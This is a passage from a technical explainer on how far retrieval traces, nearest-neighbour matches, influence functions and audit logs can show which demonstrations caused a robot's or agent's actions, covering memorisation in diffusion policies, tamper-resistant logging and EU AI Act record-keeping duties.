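Choosing demonstrations by similarity did no better than choosing them at random, though the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −4.2 to +4.5 points, so a small benefit or harm is possible. All the candidates showed the right task, and similarity may help mostly with finding the task. When the researchers mixed in demonstrations of another task from a different-looking scene, the five most similar demonstrations all came from the right task, but only about half did when the two tasks shared a scene.

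The study used the same step-by-step search for similar frames with all four pools and varied only the demonstrations in each pool. The advantage of choosing by utility also disappeared when the pool grew to ten. The result therefore doesn't show that similarity is useless in retrieval, but it does weaken a natural reading of the trace. "The robot used this demonstration because it was the most similar" may accurately describe the selection, but the demonstration may still have contributed less to the outcome than one the search didn't select.

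Even after 600 runs per task, the scores are also too unreliable for an investigator to safely blame a single demonstration. When Li and colleagues computed them separately from each half of the starting positions, the two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.14. The scores are still informative in aggregate, as the 22.6-point gap between the best and worst pools shows.

These tests measured success over whole episodes. A swap test for one action would keep the camera image fixed, replace one of the four frames and compare the outputs. The engineer would also have to repeat the unchanged query several times, because this model's actions varied between runs even with its random number generator reset. A change after the swap is evidence that the frame affected the action only if it exceeds that variation.

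All the results on choosing demonstrations come from one version of one model. Three other published versions failed the pool-swap check on four tasks. One of them succeeded in the same four of 40 episodes whether it was given the right or the wrong demonstrations. Li and colleagues point out that a model would behave this way if it ignored its context, but also if it were bad at the tasks. In either case the program would log four retrieved frames for every step, and the log would look as informative as one from a model that uses them.

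### Language-model agents that retrieve past episodes

Some agents built on language models add their own completed tasks to the store. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three such agents, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer questions about health records, one plans a path for a car, and one identifies attacks on a network. Before each task, the agent retrieves one to four past tasks and its answers to them.

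For all three agents, the researchers found that the more similar a task was to the retrieved tasks, the more similar the agent's answer tended to be to the retrieved answers. They call this pattern experience following. The correlation doesn't by itself show that the agents used the retrieved records. Similar tasks often have similar correct answers, so an agent that never read the records could produce the same correlation.

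A second experiment on the driving agent is closer to a swap test. For each task, the researchers kept the same retrieved records but replaced the agent's past answers with correct ones. Performance improved immediately, so the agent was using the answers. When the agent stored everything it did, the performance gap between the original and corrected versions also widened over time, as the agent copied old mistakes into new answers, which then became examples.

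The effect depends on what the agent stores. Xiong and colleagues compared a fixed set of initial records with three rules for adding new ones. The strict rule, a stand-in for human review, kept only answers that passed a comparison with the correct one. The automatic rule used a language model to choose which answers to keep.

| Rule for adding records | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
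|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Add if a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Add if correct (strict) | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The health-records agent did worse with about 2,400 unfiltered records than with its original 100. Under the strict rule, the driving agent eventually did slightly better with its own past answers than with the correct ones, perhaps because a model can imitate its own successful answers more easily.

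A log of retrievals can help clean such a store. Xiong and colleagues deleted records that the agent had retrieved several times with poor results. With the strict check, this raised accuracy on health records from 38.9% to 42.7%, but with a language model as the judge, it lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%. The log shows which records were retrieved for a task, but this method also needs a reliable judgement of whether the task went badly.

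Deleting a bad record may also come too late to remove the error. Many agents summarise their experience as general rules, and *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how an error can survive the deletion of the rule that contained it. Suppose a household agent has stored the rule "mugs are always in the cupboard". It searches the cupboard first in many tasks, and the program stores a record of each. Someone then deletes the rule, but the agent later summarises those records and writes much the same rule again. Tracing the next mistake leads to the new rule and then to the records, but not to the deleted rule.

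The program can make such a history visible by attaching to each record the identifiers of all rules in the agent's context at the time, and keeping those identifiers after the rules are gone. Wang and colleagues use this kind of ancestry in their analysis. They caution that it shows which rules the agent was exposed to and does not establish that a rule influenced what the agent did.

Their experiments suggest that storing rules can reduce an agent's success. Over nine combinations of three language models and three sets of simulated tasks, agents that stored only records of past tasks succeeded in 53.5% of new ones. The rate was 49.0% for agents that stored only rules and summaries, and 49.3% for agents that stored these along with the records. The researchers' own design, which writes temporary guidance from the records for each task and then discards it, succeeded in 59.9%. When they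 kept the guidance for later tasks instead, success fell in all four settings they tried. The largest drop was from 54.7% to 26.7%, and the smallest was from 96.0% to 92.7%. This fits the account of errors returning through new rules, but lower success could have other causes, and the researchers claim only an association between earlier and later rules.

Discarding the guidance makes tracing harder because the text that shaped the action no longer exists. The program can solve this by saving a copy in a log that the agent cannot search. An engineer could then run the same task several times each with and without the guidance and compare the actions. Testing whether an old rule caused a much later mistake requires a replay, as with ZIP, in which the engineer removes the rule at its first use and lets the agent rebuild its memory from there.

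## Nearest training examples as explanations of networks that keep no store

Most robot policies are networks that don't search stored examples when they run. An engineer can still try to explain a puzzling action by searching the training demonstrations for the closest match to the observation behind it. On screen, the result looks just like the trace of a policy that copies stored actions, with a picture, a demonstration number and a distance.

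A training example found after a network has acted supports a much weaker claim than an exemplar logged by a copying policy. When a copying policy logs exemplar A, the program has read A's action and executed it, so "A produced this action" is a fact about the computation. A network doesn't look up A when it acts, so an engineer who finds A afterwards knows only that it resembles the network's input or action. A helped to set the network's weights during training, but so did every other demonstration.

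The practice goes back at least to 1999, when Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues proposed using the trained model itself to measure which training cases were most similar to the case being explained, in *Case-Based Explanation of Non-Case-Based Learning Methods*, a paper for a medical informatics symposium. In *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021) tested whether a network's predictions depend on the examples that such a search returns.

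### Removing the neighbours and retraining

Yadav and Chaudhuri used two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object). Every layer of a network produces its own embedding, so they first had to choose which layer to measure distance in. For 1,000 test images, they checked how often the nearest training image had the label that the network predicted. Agreement rose from 96.2% in the first layer to 99.8% in the last for MNIST, and from 32.8% to 88.1% for CIFAR-10, so they used the last layer.

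Some of this agreement comes from comparing images at the last layer, where the network has nearly finished sorting them into classes and images that are close together tend to get the same prediction. Even so, for about 12% of the CIFAR-10 images, the nearest training image had a different label from the prediction it was supposed to explain.

In their main test, Yadav and Chaudhuri took each of 500 test images, removed its k nearest training images, trained a new network from scratch on the rest and checked whether the predicted label had changed. They compared this with removing the k images ranked highest by influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a prediction. Influence functions are slow to compute, so Yadav and Chaudhuri applied them to only 100 test images, searched only 1,000 training images for candidates and kept all but the last layer of the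 network fixed.

| Which images were removed | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 15 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, nearest | 0.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| MNIST, most influential | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, nearest | 21.2% | 23.2% | 22.8% | 23.4% | 19.5% |
| CIFAR-10, most influential | 23% | 19% | 22% | 19% | 21% |

On MNIST, the predicted label changed for three to five of 500 test images. On CIFAR-10, it changed for about a fifth of the test images, but removing 20 neighbours changed no more labels than removing one. Yadav and Chaudhuri found this counter-intuitive and suggest that the remaining training images contain enough information for the network to learn the same thing.

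That explanation fits MNIST well, but if the remaining images were also enough on CIFAR-10, a fifth of the labels should not have changed. A simpler explanation is that many of them changed because of the retraining itself. Two networks trained on identical data usually disagree on some images, since training starts from random weights and processes the examples in random order. It is hard to believe that deleting one of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would by itself reverse a fifth of the predictions.

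The changes in loss also suggest this. Loss measures how badly a network does on an image, so retraining without useful neighbours should raise it. On CIFAR-10, the average loss fell for every value of k, and roughly 70% of test images had a lower loss after their neighbours were removed. The deleted images were probably not harmful. If all the retrained networks were compared with one original network that happened to do poorly, the same pattern would appear whatever the researchers deleted.

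Yadav and Chaudhuri do not report how many labels change after removing k random images and retraining. If that baseline were also about 21%, the neighbours would have had no detectable effect, whereas a baseline of 5% would mean they mattered a great deal. Without it, the experiment shows that removing the neighbours leaves most predictions unchanged, but not that the neighbours caused the changes that did occur.

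### Why a matching example may not be needed

An example can match a network's output without being responsible for it. Suppose a policy computes a steering angle as a + b × position, with a and b fitted by least squares to ten recordings at positions of 1 to 10 metres. The expert's steering angle was always a tenth of the position, but a faulty sensor logged the last angle as 2.0 instead of 1.0. The fitted policy outputs 1.04 at 8 metres, where the expert steered at 0.80.

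A search for the nearest training example returns the recording at 8 metres, an exact match for the situation. The engineer can delete it, or the faulty one at 10 metres, and fit the weights again:

| Deleted recording | New output at 8 metres | Actual change | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 metres (nearest) | 1.09 | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| 10 metres (faulty) | 0.80 | −0.24 | −0.15 |

The faulty recording affects the output almost five times as much as the nearest one. Deleting the nearest recording moves the output further from what the expert did, because that recording was keeping the line lower. An engineer who blamed the nearest recording for the excessive steering would remove a good recording and make the policy worse.

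The last column comes from an influence function, which estimates the effect of deleting a training example z without fitting the weights again:

change in f(x) ≈ (1/n) ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training examples, ∇L(z) is the direction in weight space in which the loss on z rises fastest, and ∇f(x) is the direction in which the output at x rises fastest. The matrix H holds the second derivatives of the average training loss, which describe how much a change in the weights would raise the loss on the other examples. An example has a large influence if the network fits it poorly and if fitting it better would change weights that also affect the output at x, so an example can be close to x and still have little influence.

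In this case the estimates rank the two recordings correctly but understate the effect of the faulty one by about a third. The estimates are rougher for large networks. A network with 100 million weights has an H with 10¹⁶ entries, so programs have to approximate it, and training often stops at a point where the formula's assumptions do not hold. Yadav and Chaudhuri also note that influence functions tend to return outliers. The outlier was the right answer in the steering example, but an outlier can also appear in the rankings for many unrelated predictions, much as a hub does in nearest-neighbour searches.

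### Does a diffusion policy replay its demonstrations?

A trained network might still behave like a lookup table, as He and colleagues claim Diffusion Policy does. They built the Action Lookup Table to replace it. Diffusion Policy starts from a random action sequence and removes noise in steps, guided by the camera images, until a usable movement remains. Researchers typically train such networks on 50 to 200 demonstrations, but the networks often have more than 100 million weights, which is more than enough to memorise every demonstration.

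He and colleagues trained one on the same 30 cup recordings that they used for the lookup table. To measure how closely a new movement τ follows a recorded one, they defined a similarity score:

S = 1 − s(τ, τ₁) / s(τ₁, τ₂)

In this formula, τ₁ and τ₂ are the closest and second-closest training movements, and s is the average distance between matching points on two paths. If τ₁ and τ₂ are 10 centimetres apart and the robot stays within 1 centimetre of τ₁, the score is 0.9. An exact replay scores 1, and a path halfway between the two recordings scores 0.5.

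They then tried situations the training data did not cover. They placed the cup between training positions, moved it slowly through a square in the middle of the table where they had recorded nothing, and moved it out of the fixed camera's view. In every case, the network almost exactly reproduced a training movement, whereas a policy that generalised would be expected to blend the neighbouring movements. For example, with the cup midway between four training positions, the network's path closely followed the recording for one of them.

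When one test replaced the fixed camera's view with a picture of a cat or a dog, the network again produced a sequence close to a recorded one. On unfamiliar input, it tended to fall back on the same one or two recordings. Of the seven disturbed scenes in which the cup stood at a training position, the network chose the right recording in five and a wrong one in two. He and colleagues note that the score measures recall, not whether the movement was good.

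A matching path is much better evidence than a similar-looking picture. If a robot's path stays within a few millimetres of one recording and far from all others, that recording is a plausible source, even though no program looked it up. The match still doesn't explain why an image of a cat led the network to produce that path. He and colleagues also don't report deleting a recording and retraining the network. In their setup, this would probably have changed the movement, since each cup position had only one recording. If each position had several near-identical recordings, the network might produce the same path even after an engineer deleted the recording identified as its source.

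Intermediate scores are harder to interpret than scores near 1. If a policy blends two neighbouring recordings in proportion to where the cup stands between them, its path is never more than halfway from the closer recording to the other, so S lies between 0.5 and 1. For cups placed evenly along the line, the average is 0.75. He and colleagues later added two simulated tasks, moving a can and fitting a square ring onto a peg, with 196 training demonstrations each. The average scores were 0.88 and 0.82, with average deviations of 2.0 and 4.4 millimetres. Those scores are above 0.75, but not by enough to rule out some blending, and only four demonstrations per task were available for testing new situations.

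### More data and other networks

He and colleagues expected the result to depend on the amount of data. They illustrated this with small diffusion models trained to generate points along the outline of a star. A large model trained on few points reproduced those points and left the gaps between them empty. Trained on 100,000 points, the same kind of model filled in the whole outline. With other shapes, even a model trained on little data could interpolate where the training points lay close together, and they concluded that memorisation is "not absolute".

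The replaying may come as much from how long researchers usually train the network as from its design. In another test, with a third of the data held out, the error on that third was lowest after about 650 training steps, when the network still reproduced its own training movements poorly. Researchers usually train Diffusion Policy well past this point because longer training works better on the robot.

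A revised version of the study, *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies* (2026), compares three kinds of network on the same data. Diffusion Policy again memorised its actions. ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), which predicts a sequence of actions at once, blended training movements but performed poorly in unfamiliar scenes. GR00T, a vision-language-action model pretrained on a large amount of other data, also blended movements but performed well in unfamiliar scenes. In their conference slides, He and colleagues describe GR00T's behaviour in those scenes as a mix of interpolation and memorisation.

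All three learned from the same demonstrations, so a small dataset does not by itself make a network replay them. An engineer therefore has to measure memorisation in each network.

The measurement also needs a baseline. If experts always grasp a cup in nearly the same way, any competent new movement will be close to an old one, whether or not the network copied it. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) uses fresh actions from the demonstrator as the baseline for policies trained on 1, 10 or 100 actions per situation. In situations from the training data, all three policies often produced an action within a tight tolerance of a recorded one, while almost none of the demonstrator's fresh actions came that close, which is good evidence that the policies were copying.

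In new situations, however, the policies copied less. Copying fell fastest in the policy trained on one action per situation, which could be accurate there only by moving away from its training actions. He and colleagues also recorded one movement per cup position, yet their network kept replaying recorded movements at new positions. The studies used different tasks, and the distance between training situations probably matters. A network can blend two recordings more easily when their cup positions are one centimetre apart than when they are ten centimetres apart. Given the later result, "diffusion policies replay their demonstrations" is not a safe general rule.

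*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2026) tests the common view that diffusion and related methods work well because they can represent several valid ways of acting. A much simpler network that predicts the action in two steps of ordinary regression essentially matched the performance of one such method. Pan and colleagues conclude that fitting the distribution of actions matters less than people believed. This doesn't contradict the lookup-table account, but good performance alone is no evidence for it, since policies that work in quite different ways can do equally well.

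### Do vision-language-action models stay close to the demonstrations?

*How Much of Your VLA Is kNN* made a similar comparison for larger models on LIBERO. While each vision-language-action model controlled the simulated robot, the researchers compared its action chunk at every state with a weighted average of the chunks from the eight nearest training frames of the same task. They measured agreement by R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the neighbours' average predicts no better than a constant.

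For held-out expert demonstrations, R² was 0.78. For the models it ranged from 0.63 to 0.93, and five of the eight models were closer to the neighbours' average than the experts were. The researchers also measured the distance from each action chunk to the single closest training chunk. The models' median squared error was between 0.62 and 0.99 times that of the held-out experts, so every model stayed at least slightly closer to the recordings than a new human demonstration did. (They left out a ninth model because it outputs positions instead of movements, and tested one of the eight on only a quarter of the tasks.)

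It is tempting to read an R² of 0.93 as "93% nearest neighbour", but a network can get such a score without copying anything. Suppose that experts in the same situation act slightly differently, with a variance of σ² around their common average. The mean of eight neighbours differs from the true average by a squared error of about σ²/8. A new expert action has its own variation on top, so its expected squared distance from that mean is

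σ² + σ²/8 = 1.125σ²

A network that has learned the true average exactly has an expected squared distance to the neighbours of 0.125σ². This is one ninth of the figure for a real expert, simply because averaging and training both remove the experts' individual variation. The researchers claim only that the models' actions remain close to the demonstrated ones, and their data support this claim.

Although their actions are similar, the policies differ in how well they handle changed scenes. The researchers tested them on 420 variants of the LIBERO tasks, which changed features such as the camera angle, lighting, instruction wording and object layout. Their retrieval policy with several inputs dropped from 91.7% to 82.4%, the smallest fall of any policy they tested, while π0-FAST dropped from 90.6% to 25.7%.

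When the researchers used π0-FAST's own image representation, after fine-tuning, as the embedding for a plain lookup, the lookup succeeded in 74.0% of the same variants. A poor encoder is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the network failed in changed scenes. The representation held most of the information needed to find a useful demonstration, but the rest of the network didn't use it as a lookup would. So a model can match its neighbours' actions on familiar scenes without behaving like a nearest-neighbour policy when the scene changes.

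LIBERO also makes resemblance likely. It has about 42 demonstrations per task, and the test scenes differ little from the recorded ones, so most good movements may resemble a recording. The researchers acknowledge that this dense coverage may favour retrieval, and that even their changed scenes mostly leave the required movement the same. A high R² on LIBERO shows that the tasks can largely be done by repeating recorded movements. It cannot show what a model would do in a kitchen where the recorded movement no longer works, and it doesn't identify which demonstration led the model to act as it did.

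### Estimating what each demonstration contributed

Data attribution tries to answer that last question by estimating how a trained network would differ if its training data were different. One approach uses influence functions, and another trains many networks on random subsets of the demonstrations and uses regression to find which demonstrations tend to improve the result. The second approach resembles the random pools in *Similar Is Not Useful*, but it takes far more compute because a new network must be trained on every subset, whereas the pools only require putting a new set of frames in a model's context.

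*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) adapts influence functions to robot policies. It runs the trained policy several times and records which episodes succeed. It then estimates how much each demonstration made the actions in successful episodes more likely and those in failed episodes less likely. This suits robots better than scoring single predictions, because a demonstration can affect an episode through the policy's weights even if it looks unlike anything in that episode.

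Agia and colleagues tested the scores by retraining policies on selected demonstrations and measuring their success. This is the right kind of test because it changes the data and observes the result. But it validates the ranking only for groups of demonstrations and for average success. Explaining why a robot dropped a particular glass requires a test of that one action.

For a dataset as small as the 30 cup recordings, an engineer could run such a test directly by training 40 networks and giving each the disputed observation. Ten would be trained on all the recordings, ten without the recording nearest to that observation, ten without the one that data attribution ranks highest, and ten with a different randomly chosen recording left out of each. The first ten would show how much the action varies by chance, and the random deletions would provide the baseline that Yadav and Chaudhuri's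 experiment lacked. If the action changes only when the nearest recording is left out, the engineer has good grounds to say that this kind of network needs that recording to act as it did.

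## What an audit trail must record and what it can prove

A link from each decision to stored records gives an auditor only part of what they need, although Hazard and colleagues present nearest-neighbour methods as a promising path to "fully auditable" machine learning. An engineer can test a disputed action only if the program also saved the observation behind it. An audit trail keeps each trace with enough context for an outsider to reproduce and check the decision.

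### What the program has to save

| Item | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| Observation and time | Every rerun starts from it |
| Encoder version | Another version gives the same picture a different embedding |
| Store version | Later additions and deletions change the neighbours |
| Search settings, software version and random seed | They determine which exemplars the search returns |
| Anything the policy remembers from earlier steps | It can change the result for the same observation |
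| Exemplar IDs, distances and weights, including the runner-up | They identify the sources and show how close the choice was |
| Correction or alignment | It can change the action without changing the exemplars |
| Computed action and executed action | Limits on the motors can make them differ |

Designers may easily overlook what the policy remembers. *Training-free Behavior Cloning* describes an optional setting of Behavior Predictive Control (BPC) for tasks in which similar views call for different actions at different times. The policy keeps an estimate t̂ of how far it has got, from 0 at the start of the task to 1 at the end. It computes this from the progress of the windows it used at the previous step, then multiplies the probability of choosing each stored window i by

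exp(−|tᵢ − t̂| / τ)

where tᵢ is the window's own progress through its demonstration and τ sets how strictly the two must agree. Suppose two windows match the robot's history equally well, one at progress 0.1 and the other at 0.9, and τ is 0.1. If t̂ is 0.8, the policy favours the later window by a factor of about 400. If t̂ is 0.2, it favours the earlier one by the same factor. An investigator who has the observation and the store but not t̂ can't tell which window the policy would have chosen.

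BPC also uses random functions in its correction and in one of its two retrieval methods, with 16,384 in each for the simulated tasks. It draws them once, during fitting. Saving the functions is safer than saving only the seed, because another version of the software may generate different numbers from the same seed. In the same tasks, the program limits each component of an action to between −1 and 1. If the formula gives 1.3 and the robot executes 1.0, the log needs both values, because the arithmetic would look wrong with only 1.0 and the robot's actual action would be missing with only 1.3.

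The list of exemplars takes up very little space. A robot that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 actions an hour. With 13 exemplars per action and 16 bytes for each exemplar's ID, distance and weight, the lists come to about 7.5 megabytes. Embeddings of 1,024 numbers add about 150 megabytes, and one 50-kilobyte camera image per action adds 1.8 gigabytes. A designer short of storage will therefore want to drop the images first, which limits what an investigator can check:

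| What the investigator reruns | What must be on file | Faults this can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The final calculation | Recorded actions, weights and correction | A mistake in combining the actions |
| The search | The above, plus the embedding, store and settings | A missed or wrongly ranked exemplar |
| The whole decision | The above, plus the image and encoder | A wrong encoder version or a corrupted embedding |

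One compromise is to save every embedding but keep images only for the minutes around an unusual event, such as an emergency stop. This fails if nobody notices a fault until weeks later.

### A drone that took the wrong opening

*Training-free Behavior Cloning* describes a drone that flew a figure-eight course through two gates, using four demonstrations of about 33.5 seconds each. The drone had to pass through the bottom of the left gate near the start and through the top near the end, and the camera views at the two moments were similar. Eight of ten flights succeeded. In one failure the drone repeated a section of the course, and in the other it went through the bottom of the gate at the end. The researchers attribute both failures to the similar views.

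The invented trace below shows a failure of the second kind. To keep the arithmetic short, the policy takes an unweighted average of the two nearest exemplars. The drone enters the lower opening at 32 seconds, but the engineer starts from 31 seconds, when the drone began to descend.

| Exemplar | Time in its recording | Distance | Recorded climb speed | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 2 | 2.1 s | 0.40 | −0.5 m/s | Yes |
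| Demonstration 4 | 1.9 s | 0.42 | −0.3 m/s | Yes |
| Demonstration 1 | 31.0 s | 0.45 | +0.4 m/s | No |

The engineer first repeats the calculation. The average of −0.5 and −0.3 is −0.4, which matches both the computed and the executed action in the log, so neither the arithmetic nor the motors caused the descent. The engineer then watches the two recordings. Both experts correctly descended towards the lower opening two seconds into the course, so the recordings are good. Both recorded actions were descents, so averaging them did not create the problem either.

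The remaining possibilities are that the store has no suitable example, or that it has one and the search ranked it too low. Demonstration 1, which came third, shows an expert climbing at the right stage of the course, so the fault is a bad match. In a large store, the engineer could ask an expert what the drone should have done and then find the highest-ranked exemplar with a similar action. If that exemplar is in third place, the distance measure is probably at fault, while 40,000th place suggests that the store has nothing close enough to help.

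With slightly different evidence, the same steps would have led to another cause:

| Cause | What the engineer would have found | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| Bad recording | Demonstration 2 shows an expert taking the lower opening at the end by mistake | Correct or delete it |
| Bad match | The experts acted well, but at another stage of the course | Change the encoder or distance |
| Bad combination | One exemplar climbs and the other descends, and the drone flies level between the openings | Use fewer exemplars or favour the larger group |
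| Gap in the store | No recording shows the drone's present situation | Record a new demonstration |

Taking progress into account could fix the bad match. Demonstration 2 at 2.1 seconds is at progress 0.06, and demonstration 1 at 31 seconds is at 0.93. If the drone's own estimate is 0.92 and τ is 0.1, BPC's factor favours demonstration 1 by about 5,000 to 1. Before relying on this change, the engineer should also rerun queries from successful flights, because it could spoil matches that used to work. The change also makes the policy depend on its earlier matches. If the drone loses its place, the wrong estimate can keep producing matches to the wrong part of the course, so a later investigation would have to find the step where the estimate first went wrong.

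Faults can also lie outside the list of exemplars. If a policy adds a correction, the engineer has to compare the action with and without it. For example, if the combined exemplars give a climb of 0.3 metres per second and the correction is −0.5, the drone descends at 0.2 metres per second. A robot that aligns a recording with an object can replay a good recording from the wrong place. Several faults can also occur in one flight. A bad match can take the drone somewhere no expert flew, where it crashes because the store has no suitable exemplar.

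### Adding, correcting and deleting exemplars

A new demonstration can fill a gap as soon as the next query, but only if the search finds it. The engineer should rerun the search on the observation saved from the failure and check that the new exemplar ranks first. If it doesn't, recording more demonstrations of the same kind may not help.

When an engineer corrects a recorded action, the program has to change every stored window that contains it. Most of BPC's windows in simulation span 20 steps, so one action in the middle of a demonstration appears in 20 of them. The engineer should also save the corrected demonstration as a new version and keep the old one, since the policy's earlier actions came from that version.

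Deleting an exemplar stops the policy from copying it immediately. However, any encoder, distance or correction that someone fitted using the exemplar still reflects it. Suppose a policy adds the same correction w to every action, and an engineer fits it to n recordings by ridge regression, the method BPC uses, with a penalty of 0.1:

w = (sum of the errors to correct) / (n + 0.1)

Suppose nine recordings each have an error of 0, and one faulty recording has an error of 1.0. The correction is 1.0/10.1, or about 0.1. After the engineer deletes the faulty recording, the policy can no longer retrieve it but still adds about 0.1 to every action. The correction becomes 0 only when the engineer refits it to the remaining nine recordings.

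*Training-free Behavior Cloning* notes that deleting a demonstration does not remove its influence on a neural network until someone updates the model. The same is true of BPC's own fitted parts and of the encoder in the Action Lookup Table, which He and colleagues trained on the demonstrations the table later retrieves.

| Part of the policy | BPC with raw pixels or a ready-made encoder | BPC with 3D scans | Action Lookup Table |
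|---|---|---|---|
| Stored actions | Gone at once | Gone at once | Gone at once |
| Encoder | Not trained on the demonstrations | Influence stays until retraining | Influence stays until retraining |
| Fitted distance | Influence stays until refitting | Influence stays until refitting | None apart from the encoder |
| Fitted correction | Influence stays until refitting | Influence stays until refitting | None |

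After deleting a recording from BPC's store, an engineer has to recompute the errors that the correction should remove and fit everything again. Subtracting the recording from the correction isn't enough, because the program computes those errors by predicting each expert action from similar windows in other parts of the store, and some of those windows may belong to the deleted recording. Recomputing and refitting take minutes at most for the versions without a specially trained encoder. For 3D scans, the researchers trained a separate encoder for 2,000 steps on each task's demonstrations, and the engineer would have to repeat that too.

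The lookup table's encoder learned to give different moments different embeddings. It learned this partly by separating other recordings from one that has since been deleted, so the deleted recording may still affect the distances between the remaining ones. Retraining without that recording removes its influence but changes all the embeddings. The engineer then has to encode every remaining frame again and recheck the similarity threshold below which the robot refuses to copy. Some scenes that used to match correctly may no longer do so.

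An engineer can measure a recording's remaining influence after deletion by running saved queries through two copies of the policy and comparing their actions. The recording is deleted from both copies, but only one is then refitted. Both copies should use the same random functions, or the comparison will include differences unrelated to the recording.

### What the trail leaves open

The drone's audit trail shows that two experts descended two seconds into the course, but not why they chose their speed. One may have slowed down to be careful and the other because the sun was in their eyes. A designer can ask experts to comment on their recordings, but even the person who flew may be guessing when they explain it afterwards.

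The trail also can't establish that a precedent suited the new case. A small distance means only that the two situations were alike in the features the policy compared. If the expert flew in still air and the drone is in a crosswind that its sensors don't measure, the trail can show a nearly perfect match for an action that sends the drone into the gate. An investigator would need another source, such as weather records, to learn about the wind.

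The trail also does not settle who is responsible. The trace leads to demonstrations 2 and 4, whose pilots flew correctly. Other people chose a distance measure that did not separate the start of the course from the end, decided that four demonstrations were enough, and approved the flight. If the log records only who made each demonstration, the pilots may be the only people named in it. A company can reduce this problem by recording who approved each version of the encoder, settings and store, but deciding who was at fault still depends on what each person knew and what their job required.

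### Provenance and tampering

A recording's provenance is the history of how it came to be in the store. It should include who made the recording, when, with what equipment, and any later changes. In He and colleagues' cup experiments, for example, cameras tracked markers on a person's palm and fingers, and software turned the hand's position into a position for the robot's gripper. If a marker slipped, the store could contain a bad action even though the person moved correctly, and an investigator without the calibration records might blame the person.

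Software generates some demonstrations. The simulated tabletop tasks used to test BPC, for example, come from MimicGen, which generates many demonstrations from a few human ones. The record for a generated exemplar should identify the human demonstration it came from, so that an engineer who finds a mistake in the original can also find every generated demonstration that inherited it.

An instance-based policy is easy to tamper with because a single record can control what it does in a particular place. Suppose an attacker adds exemplar C to the two-exemplar robot's store, at (0.1, 0) with a right turn. The robot at (0, 0) now copies C instead of A and turns right. The trace identifies C at once, which is an advantage over a tampered neural network. But if the attacker then deletes C and the company keeps only the current store, the log contains an ID that matches no stored record. Keeping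 every past version of the store prevents this.

The company may also want to change the log after an accident. A common safeguard is for each entry to include a hash of the previous one, so that changing an old entry alters every later hash. If the company regularly sends the latest hash to an outside party, that party can detect any later rewriting. The hashes can't reveal that an entry was false when written, for example because of a faulty clock or software designed to falsify records.

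Hazard and colleagues propose a measure that could help find suspicious records before they cause harm. They call it conviction, and it compares how surprising a record is with the average:

conviction = average surprisal / surprisal of this record

A record's surprisal is its typical distance to its neighbours divided by the model's usual error in that region. Its conviction is the average surprisal divided by its own. If the distance is 6, the usual error is 2 and the average surprisal is 1, the record's surprisal is 3 and its conviction is 0.33. Low conviction means the record fits poorly with the others. A reviewer could start with low-conviction records but should not delete them automatically, since a rare and valuable recording of an emergency would also score low. If an attacker copies an ordinary record with 100 features and alters only the action, the altered copy might get a fairly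 normal score.

### The people in the recordings

Recordings can show the people who made them, bystanders and the inside of someone's home. He et al. kept their demonstrators out of the camera's view to give the policy cleaner images, a step that would also protect privacy. They argue that memorising training data is undesirable in image generation, because of privacy and copyright, but beneficial for robots. That is reasonable for a gripper's path towards a cup, but less so for the accompanying images if someone recorded them in a private kitchen.

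The robot can act using only the lookup table's embeddings, frame numbers and recorded actions, so it doesn't need to carry the pictures. The company could keep them in an archive that few people can open. Destroying them would protect privacy better, but then nobody could look at a retrieved scene or re-encode it with a new encoder. BPC's real-world robots used images of only 16 × 16 pixels, which are probably too coarse to identify a face, but a reviewer would also learn very little from them.

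If the company erases a person's recording at their request, it may no longer be able to reproduce the actions that came from it. It could delete the pictures and keep the recorded gripper speeds under an anonymous ID, but it could then repeat only the final calculation, not the search. The log needs the same care as the store, because it contains images of everyone the robot has passed.

### What European law requires

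*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include those used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and some AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it goes on sale, and oversee its operation.

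Article 12 doesn't specify which data will achieve this. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* advises companies to choose the data based on their risk assessment and the system's purpose. It also links the article to unique identifiers for datasets and training runs, which are similar to the store and encoder versions that a reproducible trace needs.

The article sets specific logging requirements for remote biometric identification, which compares a person's face or other features with a database. The log must contain at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Although this kind of identification searches through stored examples, the minimum list includes neither the distance to the match nor the next-closest example. A log could therefore meet the requirements without showing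 how close the match was.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties when it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, 2026, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

| Duty | Date |
|---|---|
| Logging for high-risk uses in Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
| Logging for high-risk AI in products under Annex I | From 2 August 2028 |
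| Equivalent requirements for high-risk AI in machinery | By 2 August 2028 |
| Explanation of individual decisions (Article 86) | From 2 August 2026 on paper |

Many robots fall under the third row. The amendment moved machinery to a separate part of Annex I and required the European Commission to write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 according to a timetable by the trade association AREA (2026). The exact logging duty for such a robot will depend on those requirements and on whether its AI counts as high-risk. The amendment's preamble excludes from "safety component" any AI meant solely for purposes such as automation or better performance. A policy that only decides how to pick up boxes may be exempt from the duty on that ground, but one intended to stop the robot before it hits someone probably won't be.

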